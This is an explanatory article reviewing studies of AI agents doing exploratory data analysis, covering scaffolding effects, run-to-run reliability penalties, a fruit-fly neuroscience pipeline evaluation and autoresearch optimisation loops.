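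Scaffolding, the program around the model that organises its work, mostly lowered scores. Liu and colleagues compared their plain setup with versions that added a planning stage, a memory or a team of several agents, using three models on three databases. Memory and teams of agents each lowered the score in all nine combinations of model and database. GPT-5 mini's score on the hospital data fell from 28.8% to 12.7% when it worked as a team. Planning raised the score in two combinations, both on company data, by 5.3 points for Qwen3-30B and 3.5 for GPT-5 mini. These are small or older models, but the October 2026 study of DataClawBench also found that splitting the work among specialist agents lowered the accuracy of much stronger ones.

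Size did not help much either. Among the older Qwen2.5 models, a tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised accuracy by less than three points. Newer Qwen models with only 3 or 4 billion active parameters explored for longer on the hospital and company data, which Liu and colleagues credit to training aimed at reasoning and agent work. That is plausible, but the generations differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

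### Finding the faulty suppliers

Deep Data Research measures how much an agent finds, but not whether it would find the same things again. In May 2026, *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues) tested this by running the same task repeatedly. All eight authors worked at deepsense.ai, an AI consultancy, when they contributed. The firm's sales page, *Custom Datasets for LLM/VLM Evaluation and Training*, presents its public tests as samples of the larger private datasets it builds for clients. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary scores mislead, although it has published the data for others to check.

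The task uses records from a simulated supply chain for everyday goods. Producers sell to a wholesaler, which supplies the stores where customers shop. Some producers deliver poor batches of certain products. No column records quality, but customers who have bought a bad product change what they buy, which affects store sales, store orders and the wholesaler's allocations. The agent has to trace the goods back and list the producer and product pairs responsible.

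This is less open than Deep Data Research because the agent only has to decide which evidence is relevant, as in DataClawBench. The score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct pairs in the agent's list by the number of pairs that appear in either its list or the true one. If four pairs are faulty and the agent names five, three of them correctly, six different pairs appear in total and the score is 3/6 = 0.5. Wrong pairs lower the score, so an agent can't do well by naming every supplier.

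Łabędzki and colleagues tested eight models, seven of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 15 configurations. They ran each configuration five times in each of four conditions, or 300 runs in all. The average score was 0.409 with the raw data and a short prompt, 0.397 with extra summary tables, and 0.394 with a less ambiguous prompt, so neither change helped on average. In a different simulation with a weaker signal, the average score fell to 0.225.

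### The penalty for variation

Łabędzki and colleagues argue that a business gains little from an agent whose results vary unpredictably, because someone has to check every answer. They therefore combine the mean score with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

utility = mean × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88).

Suppose five runs score 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.49/0.6 ≈ 0.82. Raising this to the power 0.88 gives 0.84, and multiplying by 2.25 gives 1.88. Since e^(−1.88) is about 0.15, the utility is 0.6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.09. An agent that scored 0.6 on every run would have a CV of 0 and a utility of 0.6.

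Averaged over all configurations, the mean score was 0.356 and the utility was 0.151. The utility depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it, and it does not mean that agents were right 15% of the time. The formula's constants, 2.25 and 0.88, come from research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people weigh losses against gains. Łabędzki and colleagues use them to represent managers' dislike of instability, without evidence that the dislike is this strong.

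The worked example also shows a case where the ranking could be wrong. The agent that scores 0.6 every time never gives a fully correct list, while the erratic agent's list is perfect in three of five runs. If its bad runs go wrong in different ways, a user could run it five times and keep the pairs that most runs name. Runs took 13 minutes on average, so five runs would often be practical. The penalty makes more sense for a user who will run the agent once and act on the result.

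Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the mean score from 0.24 to 0.50 across the seven models tested at both settings.

| Model | Mean, low effort | Mean, high effort | Utility, low effort | Utility, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.373 | 0.875 | 0.102 | 0.695 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.113 | 0.650 | 0.026 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.100 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.353 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.003 | 0.425 | 0.000 | 0.093 |
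| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.362 | 0.385 | 0.104 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.250 | 0.342 | 0.029 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.460 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.097 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with more effort, but chance could account for the drop, since there were only 20 runs at each setting and their results varied quite a bit. More effort still helped overall, whereas Qwen3-Next had mixed results in Deep Data Research. Both the models and the tasks differ. Tracing goods back through a supply chain is a long deduction towards a known goal, and more reasoning should help with that even if it doesn't help an agent decide what to look for.

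### The July 2026 leaderboard

One simulated supply chain is a narrow basis for judging agents, and deepsense.ai has since built a broader test, EDA Benchmark, with ten synthetic tasks from different fields. In the firm's webinar *Can LLMs Replace Data Analysts?*, Szymon Betlewski, a co-author of the supplier study, describes tables with missing values, inconsistent formats, duplicate records and hidden constraints. Each model attempts every task five times, and the firm applies the same penalty for variation. The July 2026 update had these results:

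| Model | Mean score | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.18 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 here, compared with 0.87 on the supplier task at its highest reasoning effort. Its reasoning setting may have differed, but the gap is a reason not to treat the supplier result as a measure of general ability. Claude Fable 5 had the best mean, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtook it after the penalty because Sol's runs varied less.

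Even the leaders got only about half of the available marks, though they do far better on some other tests of data analysis. *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, published in November 2026 by Plotly, which sells charting software, reports that four current models pass all 43 items of a fixed exam. No model had earned an A on it before July.

### Finding a line of inquiry at all, or finding it reliably

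For many of the models in the supplier study, the problem was reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort is the clearest case. Its CV averaged 2.0, the highest value possible for five runs, which occurs only when four of them score zero. So in every condition, one run found some of the faulty pairs and the other four found none. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that repeated runs often diverge between productive and unproductive lines of reasoning. The spread of scores fits this, but doesn't show when the runs diverged. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort had a different problem, since its figures imply that it scored above zero in only one of 20 runs.

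Inconsistency between runs is common well beyond this task. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* compares how often an agent succeeds in at least one of several attempts with how often it succeeds in all of them, and finds a large gap for every model. Chance can produce such a gap. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, but in all five only 8% of the time. The evaluation also finds that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and hardly at all on more open-ended tasks.

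The July leaderboard suggests that the best models have since become much more consistent without solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 4% of its mean score to the penalty and Claude Fable 5 lost 16%, while the average configuration in the supplier study lost 58%. Variation between runs explains little of what these two models miss. They seem to fall short in much the same way each time, which suggests that they repeatedly fail to find a method or notice a fault in the data.

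It is still uncertain whether the same holds when nobody supplies a question. Liu and colleagues regraded some runs but don't report repeating any explorations, so an agent might have found a missed fact on a second attempt. Running each investigation several times would settle this. If five runs together found many more facts than any single run, the agent could find the right lines of inquiry, but not reliably. If every run found the same facts, the agent would be consistently missing the others. Qwen3-Next's gain on the company data suggests that agents don't explore some lines of inquiry until someone points to them, but Qwen3-Next was a fairly weak model even in 2025.

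A user can get better results from an erratic agent by running it several times and combining the reports. Repeated runs don't fix a blind spot, and they can mislead the user, because five reports that all omit the same problem look like good evidence that the problem isn't there.

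## A fly neuroscience pipeline: stages with and without a set criterion

Most research projects mix well-specified tasks with open-ended ones, so a single project can show how the same agents handle both. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents seven stages of an analysis that neuroscientists already run on fruit flies. The agents could compute a score for their own work on some stages but had to judge the results for themselves on others.

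### From video to finding

Researchers use the pipeline to study how the brain controls walking. They use a technique called optogenetics, breeding flies in which light changes the activity of a small, chosen set of neurons. They film about ten flies at a time in a circular arena, at 150 frames per second, and switch the light on ten times per video. They want to know whether the light changes how long a walking fly keeps each foot on the ground, compared with control flies. The full dataset has 44 videos, four for each of ten fly strains and four of controls.

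For most stages, the agent wrote a program using a small part of this data, and Horstmann and colleagues then ran the program on all of it. They wanted to know whether a scientist in the field would trust the agent's program enough to use it instead of their own. On stages scored video by video, passing required meeting the standard on at least 95% of the videos.

The trials used two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each ran in its maker's coding program (Claude Code or Codex) and in a third program, Terminus-2. Each of these four combinations had three attempts at every stage, for 12 trials per stage.

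| Stage | What the agent could check its work against | What counted as a pass | Passes (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking: follow each fly's position, direction and size | Nothing it could compute | At least as accurate as Ctrax, an established fly tracker | 0 |
| Registration: find the arena's edge, convert pixels to millimetres, repair gaps | A detailed description | Close match to the scientists' output, such as an arena centre within 5 pixels | 8 |
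| Keypoint tracking: locate 21 points on a fly's body | Labelled images, an error formula and a target | At most 1.5 times the error of the scientists' model | 9 |
| Feature computation: calculate 16 measures of movement | The formulas | Almost the same values as the scientists' program | 10 |
| Walking classification: decide when a fly is walking | Labelled examples and an accuracy measure | At least 95% of the scientists' accuracy | 11 |
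| Gait segmentation: decide when each foot is on the ground | A few labelled examples and an error formula | Close agreement with the scientists' program | 2 |
| Statistical comparison: test whether the light had an effect | Exact instructions for the test | All 60 yes-or-no verdicts right, with leeway for borderline cases | 8 |

Agents did much worse at body tracking than at any other stage. The instructions told them which errors would count and gave a formula for position errors, but the formula requires the flies' true positions, which the agents didn't have. A scientist would draw the tracks over the video and look for mistakes, or devise a check, such as flagging any fly that jumps across the arena. The score for this stage is the reference tracker's error divided by the agent's, and 1 is a pass. The best combination averaged 0.044, so its errors were on the order of twenty times as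 large as the reference tracker's.

Keypoint tracking and walking classification are ordinary machine-learning problems, and several agents matched or beat the scientists on them. All three failures in keypoint tracking came from GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2. It spent about 12 minutes on that stage, while Claude spent almost four hours.

### Scoring each version of the code

The final scores don't show where an agent went wrong, so Horstmann and colleagues reconstructed how each solution developed. They used a language model to find the steps where an agent made a substantial change and ran the result. They then scored the code from each of those steps with the same test as the final submission. The agents never saw these scores.

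In eight body-tracking trials, the agent produced more than one version. In six of those, it submitted a version worse than an earlier one, and in four, it submitted a version worse than its first. Four out of eight is about what would happen if revisions were as likely to make the result worse as better. On the machine-learning stages, agents could compute an error after every change. In every trial there with several versions, the last version was better than the first, and in nine of those 11 trials the agent submitted its best version.

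A score helps an agent decide both what to change next and which version to hand in. The six body-tracking trials suggest that agents lacked help with both decisions. Still, they would probably have failed even if they had chosen better among their versions, because even the best submissions were far below the pass mark.

### What agents saw in their own images

Claude Code and Codex let agents view images, and agents often did this to check body tracking. Horstmann and colleagues read through these checks and sorted them by outcome. In some, the agent found and fixed a real fault, or confirmed that nothing was wrong. In others, the image did not show what the agent needed to know, the agent missed a visible fault, or the agent saw a fault and explained it away. These three kinds of failure outnumbered the successful fixes in every stage where agents looked at images.

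In one run of the whole pipeline, Claude noticed errors in its record of when the feet touched the ground. It suspected, correctly, that its keypoint model was putting the head at the same end of the image whichever way the fly faced. It chose a sensible test, which was to open two images of a fly in different orientations, but it misread them. It wrongly concluded that the second fly was pointing down and mixed up the colours that marked the tips of the legs.

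GPT-5.4 made a different mistake in Codex. It tried to rotate each fly to the vertical before training a model, but a bug left the flies visibly tilted. It noticed the tilt, attributed it to the wings interfering with its estimate of the fly's direction, and changed the program to focus on darker pixels. The next image was no better, but GPT-5.4 called the alignment acceptable and started training.

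Some agents never checked their results visually. In one trial, Claude submitted a tracker that placed every fly slightly off its true position and often reported flies where there were none. A person would have seen these errors within seconds of opening a frame.

It isn't clear how much the ability to view images helped overall. Claude passed 14 of 21 trials in Claude Code, which lets it view images, and 16 of 21 in Terminus-2, which doesn't. GPT-5.4 passed 12 trials in Codex, where it could view images, and six in Terminus-2. The programs differ in too many other ways for either comparison to isolate the effect of viewing images.

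A larger test has since found similar weaknesses with ordinary charts. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) planted faults such as missing legends and swapped labels in 1,900 charts and asked agents to repair them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of seven models, fully repaired 68% of the charts when told what was wrong and 47% when it had to find the fault itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 63% and 31%. The agents also received 300 charts with no faults and left only 33% to 72% of them unchanged, depending on the model. None of the seven was among the strongest models of October 2026, so the best agents may do better.

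The agents in *VisAudit* also had a written summary of what each chart should show. When Qwen3-VL wasn't told what was wrong, it fully repaired 28% of charts with the summary and 9% without it. Much of what looked like visual checking therefore depended on comparing the chart with the summary.

Visual checks seem to work better when the agent has something specific to look for. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) reports that agents could correct their own errors when a model judged each plot against a rubric written for that problem. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about charts. In half of 30 sampled runs, one of its tools returned a poor result. The agent detected this each time and recovered in about 70% of those cases. Answering questions about a single chart is a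 much narrower task than deciding whether a fly tracker works.

### Is the missing criterion the cause?

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most when nobody has defined a criterion and they must use scientific judgment. The pass rates alone provide little support for this conclusion. Agents passed 22 of 36 trials (61%) on the three stages where they had labels and a measure to compute, and 26 of 48 (54%) on the four stages where they did not.

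The averages are close because each group contains an exception. Registration, feature computation and statistical comparison had no score to aim at, but their instructions spelled out most of the procedure, and an agent can follow a formula correctly without a score to check against. Body tracking had neither a score nor a procedure. Gait segmentation had a stated error formula and still mostly failed.

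Some of those failures were near misses. When Horstmann and colleagues doubled the tolerance, passes in gait segmentation rose from two to eight of 12. Agents also tuned their programs to hand-made labels, but the final test compared the programs' output with that of the scientists' own program. An agent could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the scientists' program where that program was wrong. There were also too few labelled examples to train a standard classifier.

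Body tracking is hard for reasons besides the missing score, so agents might have failed even with one. The program has to keep track of which insect is which among about ten similar ones through thousands of frames, including when they touch. It also had to do at least as well as a specialised tool, whereas the keypoint models could have 50% more error than the scientists' model and still pass.

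The evidence from successive versions is more persuasive because it concerns whether agents improved rather than how difficult the stage was. An agent can improve steadily at a hard task and still fail it, but in body tracking most agents didn't improve steadily. A change to the keypoint stage also suggests that a set criterion helps. The first version of its instructions gave no success criterion, and the solutions tended to be poor. After the researchers added the error measure and a target, agents referred to the target and checked their progress against it. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled test, but the researchers were still designing the task at the time, and they give no scores for the earlier version.

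A proper experiment would run body tracking twice, once as it stands and once with some labelled frames and a scoring program. If agents improved steadily in the second version, the lack of a score would be a large part of the problem. If they didn't, the difficulty of tracking would be the better explanation.

Related work from the same laboratory suggests that agents have trouble recognising errors in code as well as in images. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked agents to convert data from eight published mouse studies into a common format, then asked other agents to review the results. Without a correct solution to compare with, Claude caught 28% of the mistakes a human expert had found, and Codex caught 56%. With a correct solution, Claude caught 72% and Codex 86%, though they also raised many false alarms.

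### Why solved stages don't make a solved pipeline

Suppose that a pipeline has five stages and an agent gets each of them right 80% of the time. If the stages succeed or fail independently and the result needs all five, the chance of a correct result is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

If stages failed independently, each would have to succeed about 96% of the time for the whole pipeline to work 80% of the time. But real stages are not independent. A later stage may still work despite a small error in an earlier one, or the agent may notice an odd result at the end and go back to fix its cause. A difficult dataset can also make several stages fail together.

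Horstmann and colleagues tested agents on the full fly pipeline with two sets of instructions. One described every stage, and the other gave only the raw data, some labelled examples and the final question. Claude Code and Codex each attempted both versions three times, with a limit of 24 hours, and none of the 12 runs passed. Light affected walking in some of the strains, which gave the agents 48 chances across all the runs to detect an effect, and they detected one.

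That count implies four affected strains per run. A program that always answered "no effect" would then get the other six right and score 0.6, above every agent's average (0.23 to 0.47).

Multiplication alone can't explain this result, because agents also did worse on individual stages when they were part of a larger job. The researchers could score three stages without relying on the agent's earlier output, so errors from previous stages can't account for the drop. The table combines the results of Claude Code and Codex.

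| Stage | Passes alone | Passes within the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Keypoint tracking | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Walking classification | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Part of the decline came from model files that broke the required format. This affected nearly half of the files for keypoints and walking, so the researchers couldn't evaluate them. Agents also took shortcuts. Claude trained its keypoint models for fewer rounds, and Codex didn't generate varied training images, which it had always done when working on that stage alone. Even with every stage described, Claude used only about five of its 24 hours, and Codex about one.

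To see how much the failure in body tracking mattered, Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' tracks with correct ones. All six runs still failed at the end. When they also supplied correct inputs for the final statistics, three of the six passed. The stages between tracking and statistics therefore caused most of the failure, although some of the statistics programs were faulty too.

The mouse study shows the same problem within a single kind of task. Converting one dataset took about 26 separate decisions, and only 11 of 48 runs, using the same two models as the fly study, got every measured outcome right. Zhang and Branson later raised the average score to 91% with Claude Opus 5 and better instructions, but some runs still contained errors. If each decision had an independent 91% chance of being right, only about 9% of runs would be free of mistakes.

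### Running time and unseen videos

Training a model can take hours, so an agent has to judge whether a slow program is making progress. In one run, Claude checked on a training job and saw that it had used 458 minutes of processor time, added up across all the processors working in parallel. Claude mistook this for elapsed time, concluded that the job had been running for 7.6 hours, and killed it when it had really run for 11 minutes. Horstmann and colleagues found four such cases, with overestimates of between 13 and 42 times. In two trials, including the one with the 458-minute reading, Claude tried to stop one of its programs with a command that also matched its own process, which ended its own session.

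In all six of its full-pipeline runs, Claude worked on another stage while a long job ran in the background, whereas Codex waited for each job to finish.

Videos the agents hadn't seen caused only some of the failures. Two of the four failed registration trials met the standard on average but missed it on too many individual videos. The keypoint and walking models mostly did well on new data. For these models, agents could set aside some of their labelled examples to estimate performance on new data, which they couldn't do in body tracking.

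### Setting criteria for open-ended tasks

Horstmann and colleagues base their advice on designing such tests mostly on their own mistakes. They recommend describing the problem without prescribing a method. Their first instructions for gait segmentation named the scientists' technique, and agents stuck to it. When they removed the name, agents tried a wider range of methods. Too little detail also causes problems. Speed is calculated between consecutive frames, so a video has one fewer speed value than frames, and agents handled the mismatch in different ways until the instructions specified the output length.

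They also advise testers to tell agents how they will be scored and to accept any valid answer. They originally required agents to list the flies' tracks in a particular order, only to make the outputs easier to compare. They dropped this rule and wrote a scoring program that matches up the tracks itself.

The experts' solutions need checking too. When several agents failed registration on the same videos, the researchers found that the reference had flipped coordinates. They also found errors in the scientists' definitions of movement that peer reviewers had missed over several rounds.

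Choosing the tolerance is harder. The researchers based it on how much valid solutions vary and how much error the later analysis can bear. They report that 88% of verdicts stay the same if they halve it and 92% if they double it. But the changes are concentrated in a few stages. Halving the tolerance takes feature computation from ten passes to none, so whether agents have "solved" that stage depends on the tolerance the researchers chose. They suggest a firmer method, which they did not use, of having two scientists do the same task independently and measuring how much their answers differ.

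## Autoresearch agents: fixed scores and ignored exploration

In autoresearch, agents improve machine-learning code and get a score after every change, which the body-tracking agents in the fly study lacked. This work has produced real gains, mostly without exploratory analysis. In one experiment, even a deliberately misleading analysis of the data made no clear difference to the agents' results.

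### Draft, run, then improve or debug

The agent starts with a dataset, a task description and a metric, such as the share of correct predictions. It writes a complete program to train a model, runs the program, and reads the model's score on validation data, which are examples held back from training. If the program crashes, the agent debugs it. Otherwise, the agent changes something and checks whether the score improves. This is called metric optimization, which means repeatedly changing a system to raise one score fixed in advance.

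AIDE, an open-source agent from 2025, stores its attempts as a tree in which each new version branches off the one it modifies. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a setup in which the language model first writes five separate drafts, and AIDE then chooses at random between debugging a broken attempt and improving the best-scoring one that works. The language model writes the code, but AIDE uses fixed rules to choose which attempt the model works on.

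ML-Master, also from 2025, uses the same three operations and works on several branches at once. An attempt earns a positive reward if it runs and beats the best score so far, and a negative one otherwise. A standard rule for searching trees then picks the attempt with the highest value of

Q/n + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the attempt's total reward, n is how often the search has visited it, N is how often the search has visited its parent, and c sets how much weight rarely tried attempts get. Suppose c is 1 and N is 12. An attempt with an average reward of 0.5 after ten visits has a value of about 1.0, while one with an average of 0.3 after two visits has a value of about 1.4, so the search returns to the less tried one. Papers on these agents call this exploration, but it means trying out different programs, not examining the data.

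### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, is close to the simplest version of the loop. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. The agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, and it may edit only one file, train.py, which contains the model and the training procedure. It may not change a second file, prepare.py, which supplies the training text and measures the result. The human writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

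The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Every training run lasts five minutes, which makes experiments comparable even if the agent changes the size of the model. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

After each run, the agent keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version. In a similar loop in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the agent has instructions to revert any change that worsens the score or crashes the program, then repeat without stopping.

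Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, as Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 changes shortened its training by 11%. The test on the larger model matters because some of the 20 could have looked helpful by chance. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop that improved all three of the training recipes it started from.

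The fixed parts of the setup also rule out some improvements. The training code in autoresearch is a simplified version of *nanochat*, another Karpathy project, which keeps a leaderboard for how long it takes to train a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2. On 4 March 2026 the record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 because contributors switched to a different training dataset. An autoresearch agent could not have made that change, since the dataset is chosen in the file it may not edit.

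### Comparison with older tuning methods

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods for choosing models and settings automatically. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 settings from train.py and let classical methods tune them, while agents edited the code freely. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three runs.

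| Method | Mean best score (lower is better) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 0.991 | – |
| Random search over the settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

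TPE and CMA-ES choose the next settings from the scores of earlier ones and contain no knowledge of language models. On this task, a fixed score still allowed TPE to match Claude, one of the best models of early 2026. The gap of 0.0002 between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. The classical methods had some help, though, because Ferreira and colleagues had set sensible ranges for the 14 settings by hand. The combined method did best, so Claude's knowledge probably added something.

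### A misleading analysis in the agents' context

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these agents have instructions to avoid exploratory data analysis (EDA) in all three phases: drafting, improving and debugging. AIDE instead adds a short automatic preview of the data to each prompt. The paper *AIDE* (2025) calls this preview "not a complete EDA pipeline".

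Au and colleagues suspected that the agents would not use an analysis even if they had one. To test this, they wrote a deliberately misleading analysis and put it into the context of AIDE and ML-Master. An agent that relied on it should choose worse features (the input columns for its model) and score lower. AIDE received the analysis in every phase, presented as a memory from an earlier attempt. ML-Master received it through the file that supplies its data preview.

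Both agents used GPT-5-mini and had two hours per run on nine prediction tasks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The paper's general rule is ten runs per condition, but this experiment seems to have had five. The share of runs with a valid result, calculated from the published averages, is almost exactly a multiple of one fifth every time, and ten runs would very likely have produced some odd tenths. The table shows average scores over valid runs.

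| Task | AIDE, no analysis | AIDE, misleading analysis | ML-Master, no analysis | ML-Master, misleading analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis (lower is better) | 0.398 | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.385 |
| GNSS | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.776 | 0.964 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Wine Quality | 0.383 | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.419 |
| Playground S5E3 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.897 |
| Playground S5E6 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.326 |
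| Playground S5E7 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Playground S5E8 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| Playground S5E12 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.702 | 0.715 |

Au and colleagues call the differences inconsistent and statistically insignificant. With the misleading analysis, AIDE did better on six tasks and worse on three. Its average score fell by 0.038, but the Wine Quality task accounts for the whole drop. AIDE scored zero on that task, which could mean that no run produced a valid result or that the predictions were useless. On the other eight tasks, the analysis changed the score by at most 0.015.

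ML-Master did better with the misleading analysis than without it on eight of the nine tasks. A false analysis should not help, so the runs without it probably just happened to do poorly. Au and colleagues also ran ML-Master without the analysis for a different experiment, where it averaged 0.794 on Spaceship Titanic, compared with 0.732 in this one. That gap is more than twice the apparent effect of the analysis on this task. Compared with the runs from the other experiment, the runs with the misleading analysis did better on four tasks, worse on three and the same on two.

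The team also had GPT-5 read the agents' logs, and GPT-5 found no exploratory analysis in any of the ordinary runs. When AIDE had the misleading analysis, the agent acknowledged it in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of features in only 5%.

### Why the analysis changed so little

Au and colleagues conclude that current agents do not meaningfully act on exploratory analysis. The log readings support this for AIDE, although a judge reading logs can miss an influence that the agent never mentions. But an agent told to avoid exploratory analysis has a reason to ignore the results of such analysis, and Au and colleagues do not report a version without that instruction.

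The agents did use other information in their context. In another experiment, Au and colleagues gave them a running list of function calls that had crashed, along with replacements that worked. AIDE's valid results rose from 73 of 90 runs to all 90, and its gold medals (scores in the top 10% of the human leaderboard) rose from 22 to 38. The agent could copy the working calls straight from the list, but after reading an analysis of the data it still had to work out what to do.

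The misleading analysis may also have been too harmless. The paper's example states that 88% of the target values are zeros, that some columns are strongly correlated, and that a column called "duration" has the strongest positive correlation with the target. It does not advise the agent to drop a column or use a particular model. Its column names come from bank marketing data, which is the subject of one of the nine tasks. If the other eight tasks used the same message, an agent predicting wine quality was right to ignore it. Agents also tend to use boosted decision trees on tables like these. These models learn which columns are useful from the data, so a false belief about a column does little harm as long as the agent leaves the column in.

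Alternatively, the analysis may have misled the agents at first, and scoring then corrected their mistakes. If an agent drops a useful column, its program scores badly, and AIDE improves a different attempt instead. The loop should work this way, but the experiment is a poor test of it, because if the analysis affected the choice of features in only 5% of cases, it caused few mistakes to correct.

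The test was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. On Spaceship Titanic, AIDE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.067 in the debugging experiment. With five runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

0.067 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.042.

A test at the 5% level detects an effect 80% of the time only if the effect is at least about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 0.12, a drop in accuracy from 79% to 67%, and a bad choice of columns could easily lower accuracy by less than that. Scores vary much less on some other tasks, but that may be because the choice of program has little effect on them. On S5E7, every average in the table lies between 0.965 and 0.968, so almost any sensible program would probably do about as well.

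Runs of autoresearch agents are expensive, so samples are usually small. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) notes that studies rarely use more than three runs per task, and that the published margins can be smaller than the variation between runs.

The log readings are therefore better evidence than the scores. They make it fairly likely that AIDE with GPT-5-mini mostly ignored this analysis, but they don't show that it would ignore a useful one.

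Newer agents can change their plans because of what they see in the data. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent that was training a language model and compared the model's answers before training with those after 25 steps. The agent noticed that the model tended to repeat itself when it always chose the most probable next word, as it did in most of the validation tasks. Training used randomly sampled words instead, so the agent rewrote the training loop to produce a quarter of the answers by always choosing the most probable word. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

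Agents like this one can open files and run code themselves, whereas AIDE prompts a language model for one complete program at a time. Brilliantov and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that direct access to the data and the machine improved results more than anything else they tested. But direct access also makes debugging easier, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from looking at the data.

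### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most important missing condition is one where agents receive an accurate and helpful analysis. A good test would use a table with a known fault, such as −1 standing for a missing value, whose correction raises the score by a known amount. One group of agents would get no analysis, a second would get an analysis that reports the fault, and a third would get one that wrongly reports no fault and recommends dropping a useful column. Half of each group would work without the instruction to avoid exploratory analysis. The researchers would score each agent's first draft as well as its final program, because the agent writes the first draft before seeing any score.

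The explanations predict different results, compared with agents that get no analysis:

| Explanation | First draft, misleading analysis | Final program, misleading analysis | Final program, helpful analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore the analysis | Same | Same | Same |
| The score corrects a bad start | Worse | Same | Better, or as good but sooner |
| The first test was too small | Worse | Worse | Better |

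The number of runs needed would depend on the task. Detecting a drop of 0.02 on Spaceship Titanic would take about 176 runs per condition, or roughly 350 hours of computing, if the standard deviation stayed at 0.067. With another version of AIDE that Au and colleagues tested, the standard deviation on this task was only 0.006, so a handful of runs would be enough.

*ConflictGuide* (2026) comes closest to the missing condition. It starts AIDE from the same program each time and gives it either the score alone or the score with diagnostic feedback about how the model behaves. According to the paper's subtitle, autoresearch "improves when competing behaviors are made visible". But the feedback arrives after each experiment, so the paper doesn't test whether an agent can use an analysis made before any model exists.

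### What a fixed score supplies

With a fixed score, an agent can easily tell which of its attempts is best. The body-tracking agents often submitted a version worse than an earlier one. An autoresearch agent mostly avoids this mistake by returning to the previous version whenever the score drops. If it also changes only one thing at a time, as *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) requires, it can tell which change raised or lowered the score.

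When an agent uses a score to choose among its attempts, the quality of the choice depends on how well the score predicts the final result. Brilliantov and colleagues had agents make several independent attempts at each Kaggle task and submit the one with the best validation score. On average, the submission ranked almost seven percentile points below the attempt that did best on the hidden test data.

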